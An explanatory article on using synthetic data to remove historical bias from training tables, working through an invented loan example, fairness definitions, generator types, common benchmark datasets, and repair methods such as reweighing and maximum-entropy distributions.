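# Synthetic Data for Removing Historical Bias from Training Sets

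## Historical bias and how generated data copies it

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program, called a generator, produces to resemble real ones. The generator fits a statistical model to a real table, such as one of loan applicants, and then uses the model to draw new rows that describe no particular person. Statisticians first proposed the idea to protect privacy, so that an agency could publish the artificial table and keep the real one confidential. Removing unfairness is a newer purpose. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) lists it as one of five reasons to make synthetic data, along with privacy, larger samples, transfer to a new population and filling in missing values.

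Suppose a bank spent decades rejecting applicants from one ethnic group more readily than other applicants with the same finances. A model trained on the bank's records to predict approvals will continue the discrimination. One remedy is to fit a generator to the records, alter the generator or its output until the discriminatory pattern is gone, and publish the result as a repaired dataset. The hope is that anyone can then train a model on it (a downstream model) without having to think about the original records. The alteration is the hard part, because an unaltered generator copies the discrimination along with everything else.

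### Kinds of bias

The term "biased data" covers several faults that need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes six sources of harm in machine learning, three of them in the data.

Historical bias is unfairness in the world that the data record accurately. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the facts, but better sampling cannot settle whether it should. Under-representation is a shortage of examples from some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, come from the United States and about 2% from India. A classifier trained on it does worse on Indian and Pakistani pictures in several categories, including "bridegroom". Measurement bias arises when a column is used as a proxy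 for something else and is less accurate for some groups than others. Arrests are often used as a proxy for crimes, but police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so arrest counts overstate crime there relative to elsewhere.

Suresh and Guttag use a short story to show why the difference matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, so she collects more photographs of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague finds that his model for rating job candidates marks women down, so he collects more records of women, but nothing changes. People gave the ratings in his records, and more ratings from the same people repeat the same slant. More data of the same kind therefore helps only with under-representation. This is a problem for synthetic data, because a generator most easily produces more data of the same kind.

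Whether a column shows historical bias or measurement bias depends on what it is used for. A column headed "approved" records a bank's decisions perfectly but is a poor measure of creditworthiness. Nobody can tell which bias is present from the table alone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist, so applying the definition requires a view about what should exist. The paper also points out that skewed sampling can leave correlations very similar to those left by historical bias.

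### A loan example and the basic measures

The following invented table has 1,000 loan applicants in two groups, A and B.

| Group | Savings | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| A | Low | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| B | High | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| B | Low | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| **All A** | | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| **All B** | | 500 | 180 | 36% |

Group is the protected attribute, the characteristic that should not put people at a disadvantage. Approval is the outcome, the column a model has to predict. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes, here 60% minus 36%, or 24 percentage points. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means the gap is zero. There are several competing views on whether all 24 points count as discrimination, given that fewer people in B have high savings.

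The parity gap in a model's predictions can differ from the gap in the data. If a model has learned the four approval rates exactly and approves applicants whose rate is at least 50%, it approves every high saver and no low saver. That is 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 20 points. If the cut-off rises to 70%, the model approves only A's high savers, which is 60% of A and nobody in B, a gap of 60 points. The gap at one cut-off can therefore be a very poor guide to the gap at another.

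Deleting the group column, the obvious fix, changes nothing at the 50% cut-off, because high savers in both groups still pass and low savers still don't. Savings acts as a proxy, which is another column that carries information about the protected attribute. In real data the usual example is the American zip code, which can stand in for race. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, warn that deleting every column that correlates with the protected one might leave data of little use for prediction.

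Equal opportunity requires a model to approve people whose true outcome was favourable at the same rate in each group. At the 50% cut-off, the model approves 240 of the 300 people in A whom the bank approved (80%) and 120 of the 180 in B (67%), so it misses equal opportunity by 13 percentage points. However, this table uses the bank's own past decisions as the true outcomes, so the calculation leaves out any creditworthy member of B whom the bank refused.

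AUC has the same weakness. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the loan table, a model that uses both savings and group has an AUC of 0.78, and a model that uses only savings has 0.74. The 0.04 difference comes entirely from the group column. When past decisions were unfair, some of the drop in measured accuracy after a repair comes from the model predicting that unfairness less well.

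Fidelity is how closely the statistics of generated data match those of the real data. The parity gap is one of those statistics, so repairing it means deliberately giving up some fidelity.

### How generators work

Four families of generator recur in work on tables.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into artificial records. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial records and estimates, for each, the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make those estimates more accurate and adjusts the generator to make them less so. Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, give the standard formula for the contest:

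min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real record, z is noise, G(z) is an artificial record and D is the discriminator's estimate. In theory, the generator is optimal when its records follow the same distribution as the real ones.

Other generators count how often combinations of values occur in small sets of columns, often pairs. They then look for a full distribution that matches these counts and sample rows from it. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) describes two such generators, MST and AIM. MST links all the columns through the most strongly related pairs and counts only those pairs. AIM works in rounds, each time choosing more sets of columns that would be informative to count. Both add random noise to the counts to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output. Count-based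 generators have generally done better on tables than privacy-preserving GANs.

Diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, learn to remove noise from data. During training, a program adds noise to real records in many small steps until they are unrecognisable, and a network learns to undo each step. The noise changes numbers by random amounts and randomly switches categories. To generate new records, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Abdel-Azim and colleagues cite work in which a diffusion model for tables outperformed earlier GANs on common benchmarks.

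Decision-tree generators fill in one column at a time. They draw the first column from its real values. For each later column, they fit a tree that sorts the real records into small clusters by the columns already filled in. They then use the tree to assign each artificial record to a cluster and copy the value from a random real record in that cluster.

### Why a good generator keeps the gap

The copying is easy to follow when the tree method fills in group, then savings, then approval. An artificial member of B with high savings is placed in a cluster of 200 real people, 120 of whom were approved, and so has a 60% chance of approval. An artificial member of A with high savings has an 80% chance. Across the whole table, the approval rates are about 60% for A and 36% for B. Generating a million rows instead of a thousand only reproduces this 24-point gap more precisely.

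A cruder generator may also preserve the gap. The loan table has three pairs of columns, and the weakest relationship is between group and savings. MST would therefore keep the other two pairs, including group and approval. Before noise is added, the full 24-point approval gap remains, while the difference in savings between the groups shrinks from 20 points to about 12. A GAN would also reproduce the gap at its optimum, which is the real distribution, including its discrimination. Xu and Zhang make the general point that synthetic data carries over discrimination because it resembles the real data.

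Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, measured how closely synthetic data reproduces bias. They synthesized the training portion of two datasets ten times each, trained four kinds of model on the unrepaired copies and on the originals, and tested every model on held-out data from real people. They averaged the parity gap between men and women over 101 cut-offs. On Adult, an American income dataset, CatBoost's gap was 0.194 after training on real data and 0.197 after training on the copies. On a Dutch census, the figures were 0.292 and 0.293. AUC fell only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.921 on Adult and from 0.914 to 0.911 on the census, and the other three kinds of model gave similar results. The researchers work for MOSTLY AI, whose generator they used, and they benefit from both findings, because close copying makes the generator look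 good and a persistent gap creates demand for a repair. But theory predicts the same result, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on trusting them.

At best, a generator without bias correction can be expected to roughly reproduce the bias in its training data. Privacy noise can make matters worse for small groups, because an error of ten people distorts a count of 60 more than a count of 240. Angelozzi and Arcolezi cite an earlier comparison of four private generators in which most worsened fairness and MST did better than the GANs.

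### Where to intervene

Someone who wants a fairer result can act on the data before training (pre-processing), on the training itself (in-processing) or on the finished model's predictions (post-processing). In the loan example, they could change or reweight the approval records, penalise the model during training for its parity gap, or leave the model alone and give B a lower cut-off. Repaired synthetic data are a form of pre-processing. The other two approaches are per-model corrections, which leave the data unchanged and must be repeated for each new model. The same three terms can also describe steps around the generator, as Krchova and colleagues use them, and this causes some confusion when comparing methods across papers.

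### The datasets behind most of the evidence

Researchers test these methods on a handful of public tables, and three come up again and again in work on synthetic data.

The Adult dataset contains records of 48,842 people from a March 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and the task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women did. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 of them, more than any other dataset.

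The $50,000 income threshold in the Adult dataset is a bigger problem than the dataset's age. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the original survey and found that the threshold sat at the 76th percentile of income overall and the 89th among women. Because so few women earned more than that, a simple model can reach 92.7% accuracy on women by mostly predicting "no", compared with 85% for everyone. Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three standard corrections at each level. Reaching parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income of the time, than near $50,000. A correction that sacrifices little accuracy on Adult may therefore do so partly because of a threshold chosen in the 1990s.

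The Dutch census table covers 60,420 people in 2001, with twelve columns. The task is to predict whether a person has a prestigious occupation. About 63% of the men and 33% of the women did. The two outcomes are almost equally common, so the table avoids Adult's problem with rare positives. But it describes only one country a quarter of a century ago, and it does not record how people got their jobs.

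The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data in 2016 to investigate racial bias in the tool. The dataset covers 7,214 defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and records whether each was arrested again within two years. The favourable outcome is not being rearrested, which was less common among Black defendants than white ones.

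The faults in the COMPAS data are mostly measurement errors, so testing a method for removing historical bias on COMPAS tests it against a different problem from the one it was built for. Re-arrest reflects where police patrol as well as what people do. Fabris and colleagues note that a model that satisfies equal opportunity on these records may be fair only with respect to arrests, while its fairness with respect to actual offending remains unknown. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, add that criminal histories reflect local policing practices, that officers' labels for race are unreliable, and that nobody can observe whether a detained person would have been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also reports that ProPublica made a processing mistake that kept too large a share of reoffenders in the data.

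None of the three tables records what a lender or an employer decided about an applicant. Adult and the Dutch census describe incomes and jobs, which result from many decisions, including those about schooling and family life. COMPAS comes closest, since an arrest is at least an officer's decision. Results on these tables can show that a method closes a gap in the data, but they are weak evidence about what it would do to a bank's lending today. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism toward broad real-world claims based on Adult and COMPAS in particular.

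Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from American census surveys of 2014 to 2018, with separate data for each state, and found that the same correction had very different effects in different states. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) collects 44 tables for fairness research, though nearly 60% of them are American. As of September 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still describes a field that mostly tests one dataset at a time, usually Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. German Credit covers 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s, and a coding error makes it impossible to recover the borrowers' sex.

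## Deciding what to remove and what to keep

Anyone repairing the loan records must first decide how much of the 24-point approval gap is discrimination. Part of the gap comes from savings, because 60% of group A have high savings and only 40% of group B do. The rest comes from the bank approving group A more often than group B at the same savings level, by 20 points among high savers and 10 points among low savers. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about what the repaired records should look like.

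### Three readings of one table

Someone who believes savings barely predict repayment could call the whole gap unjust. On this view, the bank used a poor measure that happened to favour A, and the two groups should have had equal approval rates.

Someone else may think a bank is entitled to prefer applicants with savings, so that only the gap at equal savings is unjust. The size of that unjust gap depends on which group's approval rates were right. If the bank had applied A's rates to B, it would have approved 160 high savers and 90 low savers, or 50% of the group. That leaves a gap of 10 points and makes the other 14 unjust. If it had applied B's rates to A, it would have approved 44% of A, which leaves a gap of 8 points and makes the other 16 unjust. The choice also changes the number of loans, from 480 in the records to 550 with A's rates for everyone or 400 with B's.

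A third person may agree that savings matter but ask why B has less. If employers underpaid B's parents and banks refused them mortgages, then discrimination caused the difference in savings, and all 24 points are unjust again. The repair might then change both B's savings and its approvals in the table.

Statistical tests cannot settle this disagreement. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) prove a version of this with two imaginary worlds that such tests cannot distinguish. In the first, people's group affects whether they repay a loan, and their financial activity reflects whether they repay. The most accurate score combines activity with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, and the groups differ in wealth. The most accurate score is wealth alone, which seems far less objectionable.

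The two worlds nevertheless produce the same numbers. The group, g, is −1 or 1, and x is financial activity. In the profiling world, the log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying) are 2(g + x). In the wealth world they are 2w, where w is wealth. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of w in each group to match that of g + x exactly. The outcome, the group and the best score then have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so any test based only on those three quantities gives the same result in both. Adding separate columns for x and w doesn't distinguish the worlds, because a table in which w = g + x is consistent with either.

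Telling fair influences from unfair ones requires knowing what the columns mean. van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *DECAF*. Education affects work experience, and both affect a person's chances of getting a job, which they treat as fair. Race affects where people live, so redlining, the refusal of loans to people from certain areas, leads to racial differences in lending. The chain of influence is similar in both cases, and only someone who knows the history can tell that the second is unfair.

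### Assumptions about merit

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace such disagreements to assumptions about how well records measure merit. They distinguish the qualities an ideal decision would be based on, such as an applicant's ability to repay, from the columns used as proxies for them, such as savings. Nobody observes the qualities themselves, so every definition of fairness needs an assumption about how they relate to the columns.

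One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the columns measure the ideal qualities accurately in every group. A lender is then fair if it treats applicants with similar records similarly. Forcing equal approval rates would be unfair, because weaker applicants from one group could get loans ahead of stronger applicants from the other. (Even here the guarantee is imperfect for yes-or-no decisions, since two nearly identical people can fall on either side of a cut-off.)

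The competing assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the ideal qualities, so any difference between them in the data columns is distortion. Under this assumption, equal approval rates prevent discrimination, while treating similar records similarly passes the distortion on. Friedler and colleagues conclude that the choice of method must follow from an explicitly chosen assumption.

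"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim that, even if groups differ today in their ability to repay, the differences have causes outside people's control and should not count against them. The mathematics is the same, so someone who distrusts savings as a measure of ability to repay and someone who blames past injustice for the differences would both demand equal approval rates. The assumption also depends on the age at which merit should be judged. A college can select on ability at the time of application or on potential at birth, and someone can believe that groups are equal at birth while accepting that they differ greatly at eighteen.

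Friedler and colleagues see methods that alter training data as attempts to rebuild the ideal qualities by assuming that the groups are equal. A publisher who repairs a table therefore takes a position on merit, whether or not they document it. A publisher who keeps the savings gap takes a weaker position, which requires the groups to be equal only among people with the same savings.

### Three targets

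Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe fair data generation as a search for the distribution that meets a fairness requirement while staying as close as possible to the real one. The user has to supply the requirement, and Van Breugel and colleagues set out three possible ones. In the formulas, Ŷ is a model's prediction, with 1 as the favourable value, and X stands for all columns other than the group and the outcome.

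No direct use of the protected attribute means that two people who differ only in their group get the same prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, group B), for every x

Demographic parity, in the same notation, is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Parity within levels of admissible attributes, or conditional parity, requires equal rates only among people who match on a chosen set of columns R. These are the admissible attributes, through which a difference between groups is legitimate:

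P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, group B), for every r

Van Breugel and colleagues illustrate conditional parity with college admissions, where women may have a lower overall admission rate only because they apply to more competitive courses. If the choice of course is admissible, the comparison should be between men and women who applied to the same course.

The other two targets are special cases of conditional parity. It becomes the no-direct-use target if R includes every column except the group and the outcome, and demographic parity if R is empty. Most of the argument about what to remove is therefore about which columns belong in R.

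Savings is the only other column in the loan table, so treating it as admissible gives the same requirement as no direct use. The two requirements differ once the table has more columns. If it also included postcode, and the bank had rejected people from districts where B mostly lives, no direct use would allow that practice to remain. Conditional parity would remove it if R contained only savings, but would allow it if R also contained postcode.

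The targets can be applied to the table itself by replacing the predictions with the recorded approvals. Both repairs below keep the total at 480 loans.

| Group and savings | Bank's records | Parity at equal savings | Parity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high (300 people) | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| A, low (200) | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| B, high (200) | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| B, low (300) | 20% | 24% | 27% |
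| **Gap between A and B** | 24 points | 9.6 points | 0 |

The last column shows one of many ways to reach overall parity. It favours B at equal savings, and some such unequal treatment is unavoidable as long as savings affect who gets a loan. If people with equal savings have equal chances and high savers do better, the group with more high savers must get more loans. The only way to meet both targets is to give everyone the same 48% chance, whatever their savings.

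### Why error rates are hard to build into data

Equal opportunity compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

A published table contains outcomes (Y) but not the predictions needed to measure equal opportunity. On the original loan table, the model misses equal opportunity by 13 points at a 50% cut-off and by 80 points at a 70% cut-off. A model that reproduced every past decision would satisfy it exactly. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude equal opportunity from their method because the publisher controls neither the model nor the cut-off.

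Choosing what to treat as the true outcome is a further problem. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, which in lending means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. They object that demographic parity lets a lender pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates. They tested equal opportunity on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with records of who later defaulted on any account. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan under a single cut-off score.

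That argument depends on an outcome that the lender didn't decide, and in the loan table the bank decided it.

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, turns this weakness into a test for fairness measures. A measure is "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes without error always satisfies it. Equal opportunity is bias preserving, since an exact copy of the bank's decisions would satisfy it while approving 60% of A and 36% of B. Demographic parity and conditional parity are "bias transforming", because copying the record does not guarantee them and the user has to decide which differences are acceptable.

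Wachter and colleagues classed 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving. One of the 13 is no direct use, which they include on the condition that perfect prediction is possible without the protected column. A close proxy such as postcode can help make it possible, which is another reason no direct use is a weak target for removing historical bias.

Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions in areas with a history of inequality, at least where the law aims at more than formally equal treatment. But they warn that blindly enforcing parity in lending could give loans to people who earn too little to repay them, and so bankrupt some of the people it was meant to help. Developers may also choose admissible attributes that make their systems look good, although publishing the choice lets others challenge it.

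### Fair in itself and fair in use

A repaired table can meet a fairness target even when the models trained on it do not. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore call data fair for a given population if the best predictor trained on the data meets the target when applied to that population. The data are fair in themselves if that population is the generated data, and fair in use if it is the real people the model will be applied to. The definition refers to the best predictor because a publisher cannot count on users to care about anything except accuracy.

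A training set can satisfy demographic parity and still produce a model that violates it on real applicants. Suppose a publisher randomly reassigns the 1,000 group labels in the loan table and changes nothing else. About 48% of each new group has an approval, so the parity gap is close to zero, and about half of each group has high savings. A model trained on this table learns to ignore the label and rely on savings, since 72% of high savers and 24% of low savers have an approval. With a 50% cut-off, it approves about half of each group on held-out rows of the shuffled table. On real applicants, it approves every high saver, which produces the same 20-point gap as a model trained on the original records.

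Hiding the group labels can even strengthen a proxy. In the original table, the approval rate for high savers is 50 percentage points higher than for low savers in group A and 40 points higher in group B, an average of 45. Without the labels, the difference is 48 points, because savings now partly indicate group.

Van Breugel and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Adult income data. They deleted the sex column before fitting two kinds of GAN and then trained classifiers on the output. The classifiers could not use sex directly, but they still had parity gaps between men and women of 0.120 and 0.078, compared with 0.180 after training on the original data.

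The "parity overall" repair in the table above also fails when a model is trained on it. At a 50% cut-off, the model still approves exactly the high savers, so the gap is again 20 points. At 70%, it approves only B's high savers, and the gap reverses to 40 points in favour of B.

Van Breugel and colleagues prove that a model trained on the released data will satisfy demographic parity in use if the outcome in that data does not depend on any column that differs between the groups in the real population. They also prove that this condition is necessary, unless effects happen to cancel out. One way to meet it is to cut causal links inside the generator. In the loan example, approval could then no longer depend on savings, and the trained model's predictions would be no better than guesses. Real tables usually have more columns, and some may be unrelated to group, but the loss of useful information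 can still be large. Parity at equal savings is much easier to keep, because a model trained on that version of the table treats real applicants with equal savings alike.

### A world that does not exist

A critic can fairly say that a repaired table is false. The bank never approved 72% of B's high savers, and a historian who used the table to measure discrimination at equal savings would find none. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) objects more broadly that synthetic records imitate observations without referring to anything in the world, and that when a generator also produces the labels, a model is judged against another model's output.

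One argument for removing historical bias is that a training set is a tool for making decisions. A bank that wants to lend fairly needs a rule for choosing borrowers, and a forecast of what its former loan officers would have done is a poor substitute for one. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) defend this view with Aristotle's idea that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Who counts as equal for a given purpose is a moral and political decision. If society decides that the effects of race should not count, decisions should be based on what the paper calls a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which race has no effect on the outcome.

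Bothmann and colleagues would remove both direct and indirect effects, so they side with the person who blames past injustice for the savings gap. They argue that removing only some of the effects, as a list of admissible attributes allows, does not reflect what many current laws require. Their method keeps each person's rank within their own group. In the loan example, the top 60% of savers in B would count as high savers, just as in A, so 100 people would move from low to high.

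Nobody can observe this fair world, as *Privilege Scores* (2025) acknowledges, so researchers have to approximate it. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports a simulation with a known fair world. On a scale where 1 is parity, models scored 0.825 in the simulated real world, 0.987 in the fair world and 0.982 in each of two approximations. AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 throughout, so fairness seemed to barely reduce predictive performance. However, each model was tested on data from the same world as its training data, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained on fair data would predict outcomes for lenders, who work in the real world.

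Bothmann and colleagues convert new applicants' records in the same way as the training data before the model scores them. This requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made. Someone who downloads only the repaired table still needs the procedure for converting new records.

Some writers question whether there is a plain truth for repaired data to falsify. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) considers synthetic résumés that would give women better representation in the data behind Amazon's hiring algorithm. Such data can be closer to the truth than the collected data or further from it, depending on the original sample and on contestable assumptions about what the truth is. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, go further and deny that any true probability distribution lies behind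 social data. They argue that assuming one hides the choices and goals of the people who build models. If they are right, it is harder to accuse repaired data of falsification, but a publisher also cannot defend a repaired table as the true distribution with the bias removed.

The reply works best when the outcome is a past decision. A label such as "approved" records the bank's decision, so changing it amounts to proposing a different policy. But "repaid" records an event, and rewriting defaults as repayments could teach a model to make the ruinous loans that Wachter and colleagues warn about. In both cases, people who want to measure past discrimination need the original records.

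### Choices to record

Users often won't have those records. Hospitals, lending regulators and statistical agencies increasingly publish only a generated table, according to *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026). Users of such a table cannot see what the publisher removed unless the publisher tells them.

The record should include a tolerance, because real data will never match the formulas exactly. One familiar tolerance is the American four-fifths rule, which says the lower group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher group's. The bank's records fail, at 36/60, or 60%. The repair to parity at equal savings passes at 82%, though it leaves a gap of almost 10 percentage points.

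| Choice | What to record | Possible entry for the loan table |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | The groups that should not be at a disadvantage, including any combinations | Group A or B |
| Outcome | What the column means, and whether it is a past decision or a later event | Approval, decided by the bank's own staff |
| Admissible attributes | Each column through which a difference may remain, with the reason | Savings at the time of application, as evidence of ability to repay |
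| Target | The formula, the tolerance and the range of cut-offs | Equal approval at equal savings, within 2 points, at cut-offs from 30% to 70% |
| Population of use | The people whom models will judge, and how the groups differ among them | The bank's future applicants, with high savings among 60% of A and 40% of B |

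## Reweighting the data and finding the closest fair distribution

The least intrusive repair leaves every record unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this reweighing. They aim for overall parity, so in the loan example reweighing must remove all 24 points of the gap, including the part that comes from savings.

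### Reweighing

If approval had nothing to do with group, approved members of B would make up 0.5 × 0.48, or 24%, of the records. They actually make up 18%. Reweighing corrects this by counting each of them 0.24/0.18 = 1.33 times. The general formula is:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 300 | 0.80 | 240 |
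| A, refused | 200 | 1.30 | 260 |
| B, approved | 180 | 1.33 | 240 |
| B, refused | 320 | 0.81 | 260 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 48%, and the total is still 480 loans.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-correction methods, points out that weights only help if the training software can use them. For other software, Kamiran and Calders resample the table, drawing records at random, with repeats, from each of the four rows until each row reaches its weighted total. Anyone can train on the result, but it doesn't protect confidentiality because it consists of real people's records.

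They also propose a more drastic method, massaging, which changes the outcomes themselves. In the loan table it would turn 60 of B's refusals into approvals and 60 of A's approvals into refusals, starting with the most borderline cases. Approval would rise from 60% to 90% for B's high savers and fall from 30% to zero for A's low savers. Kamiran and Calders prove that fewer changes cannot achieve parity if the number of approvals stays the same. Any model that approves 480 people and reaches parity must therefore disagree with the bank about at least 120 of the 1,000 applicants, so its accuracy against the bank's decisions cannot exceed 88%.

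On the Adult income data, Kamiran and Calders got their best decision tree results from massaging and from a form of resampling that duplicates and drops borderline records first. This resampling cut the tree's parity gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing did less well. They claim only that a model trained on repaired data is likely to discriminate less, not that it will reach parity.

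*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) states the assumption behind that hope, which is that the model's predictions resemble the recorded outcomes closely enough for the independence in the table to carry over. A cut-off can easily break this resemblance, as it did for the overall-parity repair in the previous section. In the reweighed loan table, the approval rate is 71% for high savers in both groups, 21% for A's low savers and 29% for B's, so a 50% cut-off approves only the high savers and again leaves a 20-point gap between the groups.

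Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured how much of the gap remains after reweighing. They simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions and trained models with and without the weights, using a 50% cut-off. Reweighing reduced the gap in a logistic regression's positive predictions from 4.1 points to 2.1 when one group was more likely to have the outcome, and from 3.8 to 1.7 when that group was less likely to have it.

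About half the gap remained even though the simulated data contained no proxies, because the weights depend on each group's overall rate. In the first condition, the overall rates were 13.5% and 10%, a difference of about 0.34 in log-odds, but the difference between otherwise identical people was 0.7. The weights remove the overall difference of 0.34 and leave the rest of the 0.7.

Despite the improvement, reweighing can make the model miss more true cases, mostly in small groups with high rates. It pulls each group towards the overall rate, which the larger group largely determines, so the smaller group moves further. When the group with the higher rate made up a fifth of the simulated population, the share of its true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone checking only accuracy would not have noticed. The simulated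 outcomes were correct, so the extra misses were real errors. In the bank's records, where some of A's approvals may reflect favouritism, a similar shift would be the purpose of the repair.

Reweighing also cannot create new kinds of record. Suppose the loan table listed occupations, and the bank had never lent to a nurse in B with low savings. The table would then contain no such approval to weight more heavily. Past discrimination is likely to leave gaps like this. Rare records cause a milder problem, because a single approval with a large weight still describes just one person. Filling the gaps requires a distribution over all possible records, including those the bank never produced.

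### The closest fair distribution

Finding the fair distribution closest to the real data requires a measure of closeness. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖f) = sum over all records of p(record) × log[ p(record) / f(record) ]

Here f is a record's share of the real data and p is its share of the repaired data. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is infinite if any record in the repaired data is missing from the real data, so a method that uses it must first give missing records a small value of f. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the reweighed loan table from the bank's records is 0.030.

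Reweighing gives the closest fair distribution when parity is the only constraint. Requiring parity while keeping the totals unchanged determines the size of each of the four rows in the table of weights. Keeping the same mix of records within each row then changes the data least, which means giving every record in a row the same weight.

But the weights also change the mix of applicants in each group. High savers make up 54% of A and 45% of B in the weighted table, compared with 60% and 40% in reality, because A's approved applicants, most of whom have high savings, count for less, while B's count for more. A model trained on the weighted table therefore learns from two groups whose savings are more alike than those of the applicants it will be used on.

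### Maximum entropy for large tables

*Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2020) combines reweighing with a search for the closest distribution. The starting distribution, called the prior, is half reweighed data and half a uniform distribution over every possible record. This version of reweighing also makes the groups equal in size. Both halves of the prior satisfy parity, and the uniform half gives some probability to records missing from the data.

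They then find the distribution closest to this prior whose column averages match chosen values, called the marginals. Most of these averages can come from the real data, which pulls the result back towards it. The user can set others, such as an average of 0.5 in the sex column to get equal numbers of men and women. When the prior is uniform, the closest distribution is also the one with the most entropy, meaning that it adds as little information as possible beyond the averages. The approach takes its name from this case.

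Size is the main obstacle. A table with d yes-or-no columns has 2^d possible records, which is more than a trillion for 40 columns, and the obvious calculation needs an unknown for each. Celis and colleagues solve an equivalent problem, the dual, which has only one unknown per column. Its solution has the form:

p(record) ∝ prior(record) × exp(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_d x_d)

Each x is the record's entry in a column, 0 or 1. Raising a column's λ makes records with a 1 in that column more common, and the algorithm adjusts all the λs until the averages match. This requires a sum over every possible record, but both halves of the prior have shortcuts. The uniform half splits into a separate small sum for each column, and the reweighed half is zero except on real records.

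The final step does not impose parity, so it can disturb the parity of the prior. Celis and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting ratio of the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes to the higher group's, where 1 is parity. For sex in a small version of the COMPAS data, the limit was 0.85 and the measured ratio was 0.98. On Adult, the limit was only 0.23, though the measured ratio was at least 0.97.

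To test the models, they built each distribution from four-fifths of the real data, drew 10,000 artificial records from it and trained a decision tree on those records. They then tested the tree on the remaining fifth. The table shows the parity ratio in the training data and in the tree's predictions, for one of their two choices of marginals.

| Dataset, protected attribute | Predictions, no repair | Reweighing: data, predictions | Maximum entropy: data, predictions | Accuracy: no repair, reweighing, maximum entropy |
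|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.36 | 0.97, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.95 | 80%, 78%, 77% |
| Small COMPAS, sex | 0.72 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.95 | 66%, 66%, 64% |
| Small COMPAS, race | 0.75 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.96 | 66%, 65%, 65% |
| Large COMPAS, sex | 0.73 | 0.99, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.88 | 65%, 62%, 63% |
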